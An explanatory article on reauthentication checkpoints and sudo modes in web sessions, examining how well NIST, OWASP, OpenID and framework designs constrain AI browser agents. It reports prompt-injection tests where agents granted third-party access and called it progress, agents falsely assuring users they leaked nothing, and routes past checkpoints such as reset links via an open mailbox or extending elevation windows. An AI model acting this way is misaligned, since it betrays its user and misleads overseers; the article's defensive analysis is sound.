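# Reauthentication and sudo modes: the checkpoints inside a logged-in web session

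## What a logged-in session allows, and what a checkpoint adds

A logged-in web session is the period in which a website treats a browser's requests as coming from a particular user. It lasts from login until the user logs out or the session expires. During that time the browser can do nearly everything the account can do, but sites require something more before a few actions, such as entering the password again or touching a security key. This requirement is called a checkpoint, and an action that has one is a gated action. On some sites, a single reauthentication (proving again, mid-session, that one controls the account's credentials) unlocks the gated actions for a while. This state is called sudo mode, after the Unix command that runs a program with administrator rights.

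Site designers built checkpoints mainly to protect against stolen sessions and unattended computers. A browser agent is an AI system that reads pages, clicks and types in a browser, often one where its user has already signed in. It differs from those threats because the user started it on purpose. How far checkpoints constrain it depends on what each checkpoint proves and which actions sites put behind it.

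Suppose a person tells a browser agent to "tidy up my online accounts" and then leaves the computer. The browser has open sessions with a mail provider, a shop and a bank. The agent could forward the person's mail to another address, change the email address on the shop account, buy a $40 item with the saved card, or transfer 900 euros. An instruction this vague doesn't clearly rule out any of these actions. Forwarding is one way to merge two mailboxes, and the transfer might settle an old bill. Fortune (2025) reported OpenAI's advice to give agents specific instructions instead of broad access and a vague brief. Some people will give a vague brief anyway, and the outcome then depends heavily on how the three sites handle the agent's requests.

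### How a login becomes a cookie

HTTP, the protocol between browsers and websites, is stateless, meaning that nothing in it links one request to the next. MDN's *Session management*, a reference page for web developers, describes the standard fix. When a user submits a password, the server checks it, stores a record that the user has logged in, and generates a session ID that points to the record. The browser keeps the ID as a cookie, a short piece of text that it automatically attaches to later requests to the same site. For each request, the server looks up the ID and uses the record to decide what to allow.

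The browser and server exchange very little data to maintain a session. In an example from *HTTP State Management Mechanism* (Barth, 2011), the server sends `Set-Cookie: SID=31d4d96e407aad42` once, and the browser then returns `Cookie: SID=31d4d96e407aad42` with its requests. *Cookies* (Bingler, West and Wilander, 2025) revises that standard and keeps both headers. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's protocols, approved the revision in its *Protocol Action* notice.

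In this basic design, the server accepts any request that carries the string, because nothing else ties the request to the earlier login. NIST's *Session Management*, part of the US standards institute's digital identity guidelines, bases a session's continuity on possession of such a secret and requires the secret to contain at least 64 bits, which makes it impractical to guess. The same guidelines state that cookies "are not authenticators". A cookie shows that the request comes from software holding a secret that the server issued after a login, but it doesn't show who is using the software now. NIST's *B.6 Session Management*, guidance to an earlier edition, judged session hijacking to be as damaging as an authentication failure.

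Barth calls the underlying weakness "ambient authority". The web address in a request identifies the action and the cookie supplies the permission, but the two can come from different parties. *ceLLMate* (2025), a proposal for confining browser agents, gives the example of adding an SSH key (a credential for reaching code repositories) to a GitLab account, which takes one request to one address, whatever clicks produced it. So when the agent in the mail-forwarding example presses "Save", the mail provider receives the same address and cookie as if the person had pressed the button.

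### Who, what, who again, and do you mean it

The *Authentication Cheat Sheet* from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) defines authentication as checking the claimed identity of a person or website against evidence such as a password, a fingerprint or a security token. Authorization determines what that user may do, for instance whether the bank account to debit belongs to the person who logged in. A session lets one authentication last for hours or weeks, while the server can decide authorization again at each request.

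Reauthentication repeats the first of these during the session. NIST says its purpose is to confirm that the user is still present and has not walked away without logging out. In intent confirmation, the site asks whether the user means to do something but requires no proof of identity. An example is a box that reads "Transfer 900 euros to this payee?" above a yes button.

Reauthentication and intent confirmation are easy to confuse because both interrupt the user, but they fail in different situations. A password prompt shows that someone who knows the password is present, but it doesn't protect against a wrong amount if it doesn't display the amount. A confirmation box works fairly well against slips if the right person reads it, but it doesn't stop a thief, who will click yes. Authorization helps with neither problem here, since the account holder is allowed to perform all four actions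 in the example and the agent is using the account holder's session.

### Five parties a checkpoint might face

The simplest attacker is a person who sits down at a computer someone else has left. OWASP's example is a user who logs in on a public machine and forgets to log out. The next visitor has the whole session but not the password, so a site that asks for the current password before changing it keeps that visitor from taking over the account. An older page, OWASP's *Broken Authentication and Session Management*, calls these "walk by" attacks and gives them as the reason all account management functions should require reauthentication. A password prompt works well against this attacker, at least if the browser doesn't fill in a saved password.

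A thief who copies a session cookie also has the session without the password, and can use it from another location. MDN lists interception, guessing, and hostile code in the page as ways to get a cookie. *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* (Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger, 2026) describes the common route, in which the user accidentally installs malware that takes cookies out of the browser and sends them to the attacker's server. Barth points out that encrypting the cookie's contents doesn't help, because the attacker can replay the encrypted string from another browser.

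Browser makers are now countering this theft with device-bound sessions, which make the browser prove cryptographically that it holds a secret tied to the device, so a copied cookie is mostly useless on another device. Ackerman and colleagues announced the feature for Chrome 146 on Windows in April 2026. The following month, Google Workspace's *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026) announced that it was on by default for Workspace users of Chrome on Windows.

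Another website can misuse the session without seeing the cookie. In cross-site request forgery, a page the user visits makes the browser send a request to another site, such as the user's bank, and the browser may attach the bank's cookie. Sites defend against this by restricting when browsers send the cookie and by requiring a secret value that only their own forms contain. A checkpoint also stops the forgery, because the attacker's page cannot read the bank's prompt or supply the password. OWASP gives forged requests and session hijacking as its reasons for asking for current credentials before a user changes their email address or ships a purchase to a new address.

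Malware in the browser is harder to defend against. A site can hide its cookie from scripts, but MDN warns that hostile code running in the page can still send requests from the user's browser, and those requests carry the cookie. Malware that controls the browser can reach every open session, while a script injected into one site is confined to that site. Ackerman and colleagues note that malware can also wait for the user to log in to new accounts and take the cookies then. It would defeat many checkpoints in a similar way, by acting after the user passes one or by recording the password as the user types it. Approval on a separate device that displays what the user is approving holds up better.

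To the site, an AI agent looks much like the malware, with the right device, the right cookie and real clicks on real buttons. South (2025), in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, observes that agents which operate the interface directly are in effect impersonating the user, and that telling their actions from the user's is "nearly impossible". Device-bound sessions don't help, because the agent works on the bound device. The browser's same-origin policy, which keeps a script on one site from reading another, doesn't help either. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* that the agent can itself carry data between sites, both in ordinary use and under attack.

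Unlike a cookie thief, the agent is in the session because the user wants it there. A thief who meets a password prompt has to find the password, but an agent can ask the user for it, and a user who wants the accounts tidied has every reason to type it in. Whether the checkpoint helps then depends on what the user learns at that moment, which varies with what has gone wrong.

The agent may simply make a mistake. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) describes a trial of an early browser agent, without its safeguards, on 100 tasks of the kind OpenAI expected from users. The agent made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Eight were easy to reverse within minutes. The other five included an email to the wrong recipient, a medication reminder set for the wrong date and two cases of removing email labels in bulk. The error rate is from January 2025 and surely out of date, but the kinds of error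 are still relevant because most come from housekeeping like that in the example. If something makes an honest agent stop and show its user a payment before sending it, the user can see that the payee is wrong.

Text on a page may also mislead an AI agent. In prompt injection, an AI system follows text in the content it reads as an instruction. Hossen (2026), in *The Agent Clicks Approve*, put a two-sentence note on a page that the agent had to read for its task. In all 73 attack runs without a defence, the agent approved access for a third party or registered an outside address for the account's billing events, although the user's task had named neither. It did neither in the 92 runs with a harmless note instead. The test site did not require reauthentication for these actions, so the result shows what a session allows without a checkpoint; a checkpoint might or might not have changed it.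 A misled agent's reports can also be unreliable. In one run, the agent described the approval to its user as progress on the task.

The third possibility is that an agent deliberately pursues something its user did not ask for, without an attacker's influence. It might set up the forwarding rule to keep receiving the mail after its task ends. OpenAI's card does not treat this case separately, and defines a "misaligned" model as one that makes a harmful mistake. The difference from a mistake matters for checkpoints because such an agent could choose when to act, look for a way to pass the checkpoint without the user, or describe the prompt falsely when it asks for help.

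False descriptions occur even where nothing suggests such an aim. *AgentTell* (2026) covers 9,760 sessions in which agents built on six models had private information that the user had asked them to withhold. In one scenario, the agent registered the user for a community event run with several local organizations. Agents that had earlier read about the user's affiliation with an organization chose the matching registration route in 90.3% of sessions, which revealed the affiliation. Across the experiments, 34.5% of the sessions with a leak ended with the agent assuring the user that it had disclosed nothing. This kind of leak also happens through an ordinary click on an ordinary page, where sites seem unlikely to put a checkpoint.

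### Are checkpoints the only tiers in a session?

There are at least four apparent counterexamples to the simple view that checkpoints create the only privilege tiers within a session. On that view, an agent in the user's browser can do everything the user can, except the few actions that require passing a checkpoint.

Many sites remember a login with a cookie that survives a browser restart. A site can treat a session restored from such a cookie as weaker than one that began with a password a minute ago, as some web frameworks do. NIST permits a site to rate a session lower than the login that opened it, but never higher. This divides a single user's session into tiers, but the user moves up from the lower tier by logging in again, which is a checkpoint. A 2023 IETF standard builds on the same idea by letting a service demand a stronger or more recent login for a particular request, such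 as a purchase above some threshold.

User roles mostly distinguish one person's powers from another's. An administrator and an ordinary member have different powers, but each keeps them for the whole session, and an agent in the administrator's browser has the administrator's powers. Privilege levels can also change during a session. An archived OWASP page on session security tells developers to issue a new session ID whenever the level changes, though its first example, an anonymous visitor logging in, is just authentication. If a site let an administrator turn powers on and off from a menu without any proof, it would have a separate privilege level but no checkpoint for entering it. The menu would guard against accidents but wouldn't stop an agent, which could use the menu too.

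Delegated access, where one person lets another use an account, gives the second person a separate identity. An assistant who manages an employer's mailbox signs in as the assistant, so the mail provider can deny that login access to settings without affecting the employer's session. Kim and Kim (2026) built a version of this for AI agents, described in *Access Controlled Website Interaction for Agentic AI with Delegated Critical Tasks*. The user asks an authorization server for a key for one agent at a chosen level of trust. The server issues the key to the agent only once, and the agent logs in by combining it with a fresh random number from the website. In their example settings, access lasts two hours for a high-trust agent and five minutes for a low-trust one, and the site rejects requests outside the scope the user set.

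Scoped application tokens work in a similar way. Under OAuth, a framework for giving applications limited access to accounts, a calendar program might hold a token that only lets it read appointments. The token is a separate credential, and NIST warns services not to treat it as a sign that the user is present, since it can stay valid long after the user has left. South wants agents' tokens to name both the user who delegated the authority and the agent that acts on it. According to *AI Identity* (2026), other standards work mostly treats agents as software workloads with their own credentials. These approaches can limit an agent that uses the application interface, but the agent in the example has the user's cookie, so a token's limits don't apply to it.

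So the claim holds for the tiers that a site enforces within one user's own browser session, apart from the unproven menu switch, which matters little for agents. It doesn't hold for everything that can limit an agent there, because the browser can add limits that are invisible to the site. The *ceLLMate* design intercepts the agent's outgoing requests and checks them against a policy for the task. Such a policy could let the tidying agent read the mailbox but block the one request that turns on forwarding, even if the mail provider treats every request in the session alike.

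## What security standards say about asking again

Each site decides when to make users authenticate again, and several published standards offer guidance. NIST's rules are the most detailed, and they mostly limit how long a session may last before the user must authenticate again. Other guidance lists particular actions that should require reauthentication, such as changing an email address. The difference matters a lot for an agent, because only rules about actions limit what it can do before the time runs out.

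### NIST's two timeouts

NIST defines two session timeouts to check that the user is still present. The overall timeout runs from the login or the latest reauthentication, regardless of activity. The inactivity timeout runs from the user's last activity. When either expires, the site must end the session. A successful reauthentication resets both.

The limits depend on the assurance level, NIST's grade for the strength of an authentication. The current edition of *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025) defines three levels. Level 1 accepts a single factor, such as a password. Level 2 requires two different factors, and Level 3 also requires a phishing-resistant cryptographic key that nobody can export from its device.

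| Assurance level | Overall timeout | Inactivity timeout |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 days (recommended) | optional |
| 2 | 24 hours (recommended) | 1 hour (recommended) |
| 3 | 12 hours (mandatory) | 15 minutes (recommended) |

Only the 12-hour limit is a strict requirement. At the lower levels, a site must set some overall limit, but it may choose a longer one than NIST recommends. Reauthentication can also require less proof than the original login. After an hour of inactivity at Level 2, a password or a biometric check is enough to resume the session. NIST wrote these rules for US government systems, so a shop or a mail provider can choose whether to follow them.

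Once an agent is running, the inactivity timeout is a weak test of whether the user is present. NIST defines it by the user's activity, but the agent's requests count as activity too. Suppose the person in the tidying example logs in to a Level 2 mail account at nine in the morning and walks away, and the agent clicks every few minutes. The session never reaches an hour of inactivity, so the first forced prompt comes at nine the next day. NIST also lets sites extend the limits for device-bound sessions. That is reasonable when the threat is a thief with a copied cookie, but it gives an agent on the bound device more time.

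The prompt at nine the next day appears regardless of what the agent is doing, whether reading a newsletter or setting up a transfer. NIST does link authentication to the content of a session in a few places. Federal agencies must use at least Level 2 when they put personal information online, and a session that started at a lower level can be raised through step-up authentication, in which the site asks for stronger or fresher proof because of what the user has requested. A site may also reauthenticate someone when session monitoring suggests fraud, an option NIST's *Change Log* lists as an addition to the guidelines. But the session rules do not list the actions that need a checkpoint.

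NIST advises against asking for credentials before every action. People who constantly have to present them find workarounds, such as caching the PIN that unlocks a security key. The key can then respond without any action by the user, and the site receives what looks like fresh proof that a person intended to authenticate.

An even easier workaround is for a user who has delegated a task to give the agent the password. Temoshok and colleagues say that their assurance levels protect against credential theft, not against users who willingly disclose their credentials, and that few technical controls can detect or stop such sharing. More frequent prompts could therefore leave a site less protected against an agent if they push users to hand over the credentials needed to answer them.

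### Guidance that names actions

NIST's separate catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, comes closer to naming actions. Its control IA-11, reproduced in STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, requires organizations to make users reauthenticate but leaves a blank for them to specify when. The discussion of the control suggests doing so when roles or credentials change, when a system's security category changes, when someone uses privileged functions, or after some time has passed. The text doesn't mention a particular attacker. The control is in the low, moderate and high baselines, so even low-impact federal systems need it.

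Organizations can fill the blank very differently. The version for US criminal justice systems, in myctrl.tools' *IA-11 Re-Authentication*, keeps the suggested events and adds a prompt every 12 hours. Texas A&M-CC's *IA-11 Re-Authentication* limits session cookies to five days and lists no actions, so it would not require an agent in a one-day-old session to reauthenticate. Even the stricter version might not affect the tidying agent much, because "privileged functions" usually means administrators' powers, and paying from one's own account is an ordinary use of that account.

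OWASP's advice is closer to what a consumer site does. Its *Authentication Cheat Sheet* recommends reauthentication before a user changes a password, email address or payment details, ships to a new address, or adds a trusted device, and after an account recovery. In OWASP's example of a bank, a recognized device is enough to see the balance, the list of transactions needs a basic login, and moving money needs multi-factor authentication. The threats it cites, including forged requests and brief physical access to a browser, all involve an outsider who uses the session against the account holder's wishes.

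OWASP also publishes the Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS), a list of requirements that developers and testers can check an application against. Its session chapter, *V7* in the current version 5.0, requires full reauthentication before a user changes an email address, a phone number, multi-factor settings or other information used in account recovery. Users must also authenticate again, with at least one factor, before ending their other sessions. Highly sensitive transactions require at least one further factor or a secondary verification.

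The requirements on account changes and on ending sessions apply from Level 2, and the one on transactions applies only at Level 3. A site that meets only Level 1 can therefore let any logged-in session change the email address without reauthentication. According to arc42's *OWASP Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS)*, Level 1 deals with severe weaknesses that are easy to exploit, and Level 3 with sophisticated, unlikely threats. In the talk *What's New in ASVS v5*, Yardeni (2026), a member of the standard's working group, describes the new levels as relative to risk and no longer as minimum, standard and advanced baselines.

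Version 5.0 is still clearer than its predecessor. The older wording, which survives in OWASP Cornucopia's *Defenses Against Session Management Exploits*, applied to every level but let a site choose among a full, valid login session, reauthentication, and secondary verification. A site could therefore comply with the session alone, which a hijacker already has.

The chapter's account of the threat also fits a misled agent better than the older guidance does. Its example is malicious content that makes a victim's browser perform actions in the victim's session. Prompt injection similarly uses the user's real browser and session to carry out someone else's instruction. The remedy fits less well, because an unexpected password prompt might alarm a user whose page has been attacked, but a user who has just set an agent to work on the account expects a prompt or two.

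The same chapter also requires the site to issue a new session token and cancel the old one after each reauthentication. This cuts off a thief with a copied cookie, but not the agent, because the new cookie goes to the browser in which the agent is working.

If all three sites in the example followed this guidance at the highest level, the shop would require reauthentication before a change of email address, and the bank would require it before the 900-euro transfer if it counted the transfer as highly sensitive. Neither OWASP nor IA-11 names anything that matches mail forwarding or the $40 purchase with the saved card, sent to the usual address. The omission of mail forwarding is more serious.

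### Every route to the same result

Suppose the shop requires the old password before it sets a new one, but lets anyone in a logged-in session change the account's email address. An attacker who has the session but not the password can enter their own address, log out and click "Forgot password". The shop sends a reset link to the new address, and the attacker uses it to set a new password without entering the old one. With that password, they can pass every other password prompt on the site.

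A reauthentication checkpoint protects a result only if no sequence of unchecked actions in the session can produce that result. Every route to the result therefore needs a checkpoint as strong as the one on the main route, though the site can place it anywhere along the route.

Some routes into an account don't look like password settings. An older edition of ASVS, in a copy hosted by IssueHunt, describes a site with strong hardware-based login whose call center will reset an account for anyone who can answer commonly known questions. It concludes that all authentication pathways must have the same strength. The current requirement on "other information used in account recovery" applies this idea inside the session. Because it defines the information by its use, it also covers recovery methods the site adds later, which a fixed list of settings would miss.

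OWASP sets out a procedure for changing an account's email address. If the account has only a password, the site asks for it, stores the new address as a pending change, and sends links to both the old and the new address. The user has to confirm from both. If the account has multi-factor authentication, the site asks for that instead, and the old address receives only a notice with a link for reporting unexpected activity. OWASP says that Google sends the old address only a notice even for password-only accounts, and calls this risky because it depends on the user's vigilance.

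Confirmation from the old address is a good defence against a stranger who has hijacked the shop session, but it does little against the tidying agent, which has the user's mailbox open in the next tab. The agent doesn't need to change the address, because it can click "Forgot password" at the shop, open the reset link in the mailbox and set a new password. This route goes through a second site, so no checkpoint on the shop's settings page covers it. To block this, the shop would have to require something during the reset that isn't in the mailbox, such as a security key.

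The same reasoning applies to mail forwarding. A rule that copies incoming mail to an outside address also copies reset links, so whoever reads that address can take over accounts at any site that resets passwords by email alone, long after the agent's task has ended. Under the closure rule, the forwarding setting should have a checkpoint about as strong as the login for the best-protected account that relies on the mailbox.

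### Asking a separate login provider for fresh proof

Many sites let another company handle login, through a "Sign in with Google" button or an employer's single sign-on. Such a site has no password to check, so at a checkpoint it has to send the user back to the login provider. Ledgy, a service for managing company shares, asks users to authenticate again before certain sensitive actions. Users with a password confirm it, and single sign-on users authenticate through their company's provider (Agoncillo, *Why does Ledgy ask me to authenticate again*).

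The usual protocol is OpenID Connect. The site redirects the browser to the provider with a request, and the provider sends back an ID token, a signed statement about who logged in. The site can add `prompt=login` to the request to ask the provider to make the user log in again, or `max_age` to set the maximum number of seconds allowed since the user last actively logged in. If more time has passed, the provider must try to reauthenticate the user.

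`max_age` is a better choice than `prompt=login` for a checkpoint because the site can check when the user last logged in. With `max_age`, the provider has to include the login time in the token, as `auth_time`. Auth0, a company that runs login services, warns that the protocol defines no way for a site to confirm that `prompt=login` led to a new login. A separate field, `acr`, identifies the class of authentication used, and the site can request particular classes through `acr_values`.

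A site that doesn't read these fields has barely any checkpoint. The request travels through the user's browser, and Visma's *Re-Authentication and Step-Up Authentication*, a login provider's instructions to developers, warns that the user can remove the parameters on the way. Suppose the shop accepts logins up to 300 seconds old and the user logged in 30 minutes ago. With `max_age=300` in the request, the provider should ask the user to log in again. If someone removes the parameter, the provider may return a valid token for the old login. The shop will refuse the action if it compares the login's age, 1,800 seconds, with its limit, but will allow it if it checks only the token's signature. An agent that can edit a web address could remove the parameter just as a person could.

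*OAuth 2.0 Step Up Authentication Challenge Protocol* (RFC 9470; Bertocci and Campbell, 2023) extends this to applications that call a service with an access token. The application first sends its request with the token it already has. If the login behind that token is too old or too weak, the service rejects the request with the error `insufficient_user_authentication` and includes its requirements, for example `max_age="5"`. The application then sends the user's browser to the login server with the same parameters, the user authenticates, and the server issues a new token that records `auth_time` and `acr`. The application repeats the request with the new token, and the service checks those values and fulfills the request.

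An application can't get around this by renewing its token, because the recorded login time stays the same after a renewal. In RFC 9470's sample token, the login took place two seconds before the server issued the token. Under a five-second limit, the application would have three seconds left to use it, so the proof of login would cover roughly one request. RFC 9470 also defines an active authentication as one in which a user interacts with the login server in response to a prompt, which excludes a login that the server merely remembers. The protocol gives services a way to ask again, but each service has to decide which requests warrant a challenge.

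### When the provider doesn't ask the user

The site and the login provider each keep their own session, and one can end while the other continues. NIST notes that when a site's session expires and the site requires reauthentication, the provider's session may still be active. The provider can then send the site a new, correctly signed assertion (NIST's general term for statements like the ID token) about the old login without prompting the user.

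This is convenient for a person moving between applications, but when an agent is using the same browser, the end of a session may not stop the agent. Suppose the shop lets the user sign in through the mail provider, and the shop's session expires while the user is away. The agent clicks the sign-in button, the browser sends the mail provider's cookie to the provider, the provider returns an assertion, and the shop opens a new session. The timeout was meant to confirm that the user was still present, but the agent got past it with one click and without entering any credentials.

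OWASP tries to prevent this kind of silent login with a Level 2 ASVS requirement that a new session start only with the user's consent or an explicit action. That works against sessions that open in the background, but probably not here, because neither site can distinguish the agent's click on the sign-in button from an explicit action by the user.

If the shop handles its checkpoints the same way, the result is worse, because the agent can pass the checkpoint on the email address without any fresh proof. The shop can avoid this by checking when the provider last verified the user's presence. NIST requires every assertion to include that time, whether or not the site asked for it, and makes the site responsible for judging whether it is recent enough. In NIST's example, a user logs in at the provider and goes to another site 30 minutes later. The assertion shows that the login was 30 minutes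 ago, and the site can accept that or request a fresh login.

Even a site that checks carefully learns only that a login was recent, not what it was for. Suppose a person logs in to the mail provider at 9:00 to read a message, starts the agent and leaves. If the agent tries to change the shop's email address at 9:04, the assertion shows a login 240 seconds old. That is within the shop's limit of 300, so nobody sees a prompt. A limit of zero seconds avoids this. Vladimir asked the OpenID working group about that value in *How to treat a zero max_age request parameter?*, and the answer was that zero amounts to `prompt=login`. The site then asks for a login at every gated action, which leads to the workarounds that NIST warns about.

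## Sudo mode: one proof that unlocks many actions

A site that demands a fresh login for every gated action pushes users towards the workarounds NIST describes. Sudo mode is the usual compromise, in which one proof lasts for a limited time called the elevation window. How much an agent can do with one proof depends mostly on what restarts the window's timer and whether the elevation applies to one program or the whole browser session.

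### The Unix command

On a Unix system, an ordinary user can't change system files or install software for everyone. A permitted user can put `sudo` in front of a command, and the system asks for their password before running that one command with administrator rights. A second `sudo` command soon afterwards usually needs no password, because sudo has kept a record of the first.

The manual page *sudoers_timestamp(5)* (Miller, 2023) describes this record. The record contains the ID of the user whose password sudo checked, a timestamp, and details of the terminal, which is the text window where the user types commands. When the user runs another `sudo` command, sudo finds the record for that terminal and checks the timestamp's age. If the age is below the limit, the command runs without a password. The default limit is five minutes, or 15 in Debian's version of the page. Sudo updates the timestamp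 each time it runs a command, so the time limit starts again.

This makes the window sliding, so someone who runs a `sudo` command every four minutes can work all day on one password. But where the system allows it, sudo uses a clock that never moves backward and keeps counting while the computer sleeps, so the user can't extend the window by changing the date or closing the laptop.

By default, sudo keeps a separate record for each terminal, so a user who enters the password in one terminal still has to enter it in another. The earliest versions kept a single empty file per user and used its modification time as the timestamp. Version 1.4.0 added the terminal's name. Later versions added the terminal's device number and the ID and start time of the terminal session, mostly to stop someone from reusing an old record after the user had logged out.

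Even the current record doesn't identify who is typing. If the user starts a script in the same terminal, the script can call `sudo` without a password during the five minutes. A stricter setting matches the record to the parent process, the program that launched the command. A script normally runs as its own process, so its calls to `sudo` wouldn't match the record created by the user's own command. A looser setting ignores terminals. A user who has finished the privileged work can cancel the record early with `sudo -k`.

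### GitHub's two hours

GitHub, the largest site for storing and sharing code, brought the idea to a mass audience. In its announcement, GitHub wrote that it "took inspiration from the Unix sudo command". It wanted to require a password before dangerous actions, such as adding an email address or a public key, without making people type it constantly. Someone performing many of these actions would have to reauthenticate only "every few hours".

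According to GitHub's current documentation, *Sudo mode*, the window lasts two hours and restarts with any sensitive action, but not with other activity. An agent can hold off NIST's inactivity timeout by clicking on anything, but if it spends two hours just reading code on GitHub, the sudo window will close.

Some of the sensitive actions change nothing, however. GitHub's list includes viewing a webhook, a setting that makes GitHub notify another server when something happens in a repository. If the timer works as GitHub describes, an agent that views a webhook every hour to check that it still works would keep the session elevated indefinitely as a side effect.

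The user can enter sudo mode with a password, a passkey, a security key, a code from an authenticator app, or GitHub's phone app. With the phone app, the user types numbers shown on the web page into the phone. GitHub doesn't accept text-message codes for sudo mode, so a user with no other second factor has to enter the password. Someone who signs in through a social login can use an emailed code.

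An agent could supply some of these proofs much more easily than others, but GitHub describes the same two-hour window for all of them. The strength of the proof therefore matters only when GitHub asks for it. A user who touches a security key to add one SSH key has, in effect, also unlocked every other action on GitHub's list in that session for the next two hours.

GitHub's version also drops the per-command prefix. In a terminal, the user must type `sudo` before each privileged command, even just after entering the password. Commands without it run with ordinary rights, which gives some protection against accidents. GitHub elevates the whole session, so during the window, adding an SSH key requires no more proof than starring a repository. If an agent presses the wrong button, its user won't see a password prompt that might alert them to the error, though a page may still have a confirmation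 box.

Users also had no way to end the window early. When sos4nt asked about this on GitHub's community forum, in *How to exit "sudo" mode?*, a GitHub employee confirmed it and passed the request on. The user liked the feature but thought that lifting the restriction for several hours "just doesn't feel right", given that Unix sudo lasts five minutes. An exit would be useful to someone about to start an agent, who could finish the administrative work, leave sudo mode and then hand over the browser. Without one, a cautious user has to wait until two hours have passed with no sensitive action.

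### Shorter windows, fixed clocks and no clock at all

Redmine, an open-source project management tool, copied the idea with a shorter window. The proposal, Redmine's *Sudo mode*, refers to both GitHub and Unix sudo. The feature is meant to limit the damage from hijacked sessions, whether the attacker is remote or sitting at the computer. Redmine asks for the password, performs the requested action, and leaves sudo mode on for at least 15 minutes. Each further gated action restarts the 15 minutes, so administrators can finish a batch of work without interruption.

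Redmine shipped with sudo mode off and had no switch for it in the administration pages, so for a long time it protected only the sites whose administrators had found it. In *Enable sudo mode by default* (2026), Maeda pointed out that administrators were unlikely to discover the feature unless they read an example configuration file. He also argued that secure defaults had become more important and that many users already knew such prompts from GitHub. The project now enables sudo mode by default, and a site can opt out with one line of configuration. Before the change, an agent in an administrator's session on a default installation could have deleted a project without being asked for a password.

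Silverstripe, a system for managing website content, limits sudo mode to a fixed period. According to Silverstripe's *Sudo mode*, it ends when that period is over, even if the user has been working throughout. The documentation's example sets the period to 25 minutes. Logging in doesn't activate sudo mode, so a user who logged in a minute ago still has to enter the password again before the first protected change. Users need sudo mode only to change protected records, not to view them.

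The same documentation shows how easily a developer can put the password prompt in the wrong place. Silverstripe lets developers wrap part of a page so that the browser displays it only after the user has entered the password. But the wrapper doesn't protect the data behind that part of the page or the addresses it sends requests to. To protect those, the developer has to add a check on the server that refuses requests if the session isn't in sudo mode. Without that check, the server accepts the hidden form's contents from anyone with the session cookie, even if they haven't entered the password. An agent that only clicks would stop at the prompt, but one that can also send requests from the page's code might not. Silverstripe's setting for protecting a type of record similarly covers the edit forms in the management interface but not custom forms elsewhere on the site.

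Laravel, a popular PHP web framework, calls its version password confirmation. A developer marks certain pages as requiring it. When a user requests one, Laravel checks the session for the time of the last confirmation and, if that was more than three hours ago, redirects the user to a password form. Performing a protected action doesn't update the stored time, so the three hours always run from the last confirmation. Developers can shorten this default.

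Two other frameworks put no time limit on the proof. Symfony, also for PHP, distinguishes users who logged in during the current session from users it recognized by a "remember me" cookie. Flask-Login, an extension for sites written in Python, makes the same distinction and calls the first kind of session fresh. In both, a developer can reserve a page for users who logged in during the current session, and a remembered user who requests it has to log in again. A person who enters a password at nine in the morning can still open the reserved pages in the evening if the session lasts that long, and so can an agent in the same browser. The agent would meet the checkpoint only in a session that the site had restored from the cookie, for instance after a browser restart.

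Flask-Login also stores a fingerprint of the user's network address and browser type, and by default it stops treating the session as fresh if the fingerprint changes. This catches many thieves who replay a copied cookie from elsewhere, but also an honest user who takes a laptop from the office to a café. It doesn't catch an agent in the user's own browser, because the address and browser type are the same.

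### A proof at nine and an action at half past two

Suppose a developer authenticates on GitHub at 09:00 to add an SSH key. Later that morning, the developer asks a browser agent to clean up the account's old integrations, then leaves for a day of meetings. The agent takes three actions that GitHub counts as sensitive: it deletes a webhook at 10:50, creates a personal access token (a password-like string that lets a program use the account) at 12:40, and invites a new member to the organization at 14:30.

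At 10:50, one hour and 50 minutes after the proof, GitHub allows the webhook change without a prompt and restarts the clock, so the window now runs until 12:50. The agent creates the token at 12:40, which extends the window to 14:40. The invitation at 14:30 extends it again, so the session will stay elevated until 16:30, seven and a half hours after the only proof.

With a fixed two-hour window, the elevation would end at 11:00 regardless of what the agent did. The webhook would go through without a prompt, but the agent would need a new proof for the token. It would also need one for the invitation, unless someone had supplied a new proof in the meantime.

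The other systems' rules give different results for the same three actions. The table's last column assumes that nobody answers a new prompt and nothing else restarts the clock during the day.

| Software | Elevation window | Clock | Actions that pass after a proof at 09:00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unix sudo | 5 minutes by default (15 in Debian's version) | sliding | none |
| Redmine | 15 minutes | sliding | none |
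| Silverstripe | 25 minutes in the documentation's example | fixed | none |
| GitHub | 2 hours | sliding | 10:50, 12:40 and 14:30 |
| Laravel | 3 hours by default | fixed | 10:50 |
| Symfony and Flask-Login | no time limit | none; lasts until the login session ends | 10:50, 12:40 and 14:30 |

With a sliding window, a session stays elevated as long as each gap between gated actions is shorter than the window. Elevation can therefore last as long as the login session. Twelve gated actions at intervals of one hour and 50 minutes would keep a GitHub session elevated for 24 hours, since the last comes at hour 22 and extends the elevation by two hours. A shorter window requires more actions but doesn't limit the total time. To keep Redmine elevated from 09:00 to 16:30, an agent would need at least 30 gated actions, which is a lot for a person with other work to do but not for an agent updating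 project memberships.

The short windows in the table stop this agent only because it works slowly. At one gated action every ten seconds, an agent could perform 30 within five minutes of the proof and 720 within two hours. A five-minute window therefore defends fairly well against an agent that attempts something sensitive hours after its user types the password, but poorly against one that starts on a list of sensitive changes immediately. Only a window short enough to cover about one request, like the five-second limit in RFC 9470's example, restricts the number of actions as well as the time.

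A site could keep the convenience of a sliding window and add an overall limit, as NIST does for whole sessions. With a 15-minute sliding window and a two-hour cap, an administrator working steadily would be prompted once every two hours. So would an agent working just as steadily, and if nobody was there to answer the prompt, its gated work would stop. The cap would occasionally interrupt a long job, but that seems a minor drawback, at least on sites where people perform gated actions only a few times a month.

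### Whoever typed the password

Silverstripe's documentation describes sudo mode as a state in which there is more certainty that the current user is the account's owner. That certainty is reasonable at the moment someone enters the password. The site then marks the session as elevated and attaches a time to the mark. The elevation applies to every request that carries the session's cookie, including requests the agent makes, regardless of who typed the password.

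This matters less against a cookie thief than one might expect, because the window is usually closed. If a user opens one two-hour window a day without extending it, a thief who arrives at a random moment has a one in 12 chance of finding it open. With a five-minute window, the chance is one in 288. A thief who finds the window open can keep it open, but a site that follows OWASP's rule on new session tokens invalidates any cookie copied before the proof.

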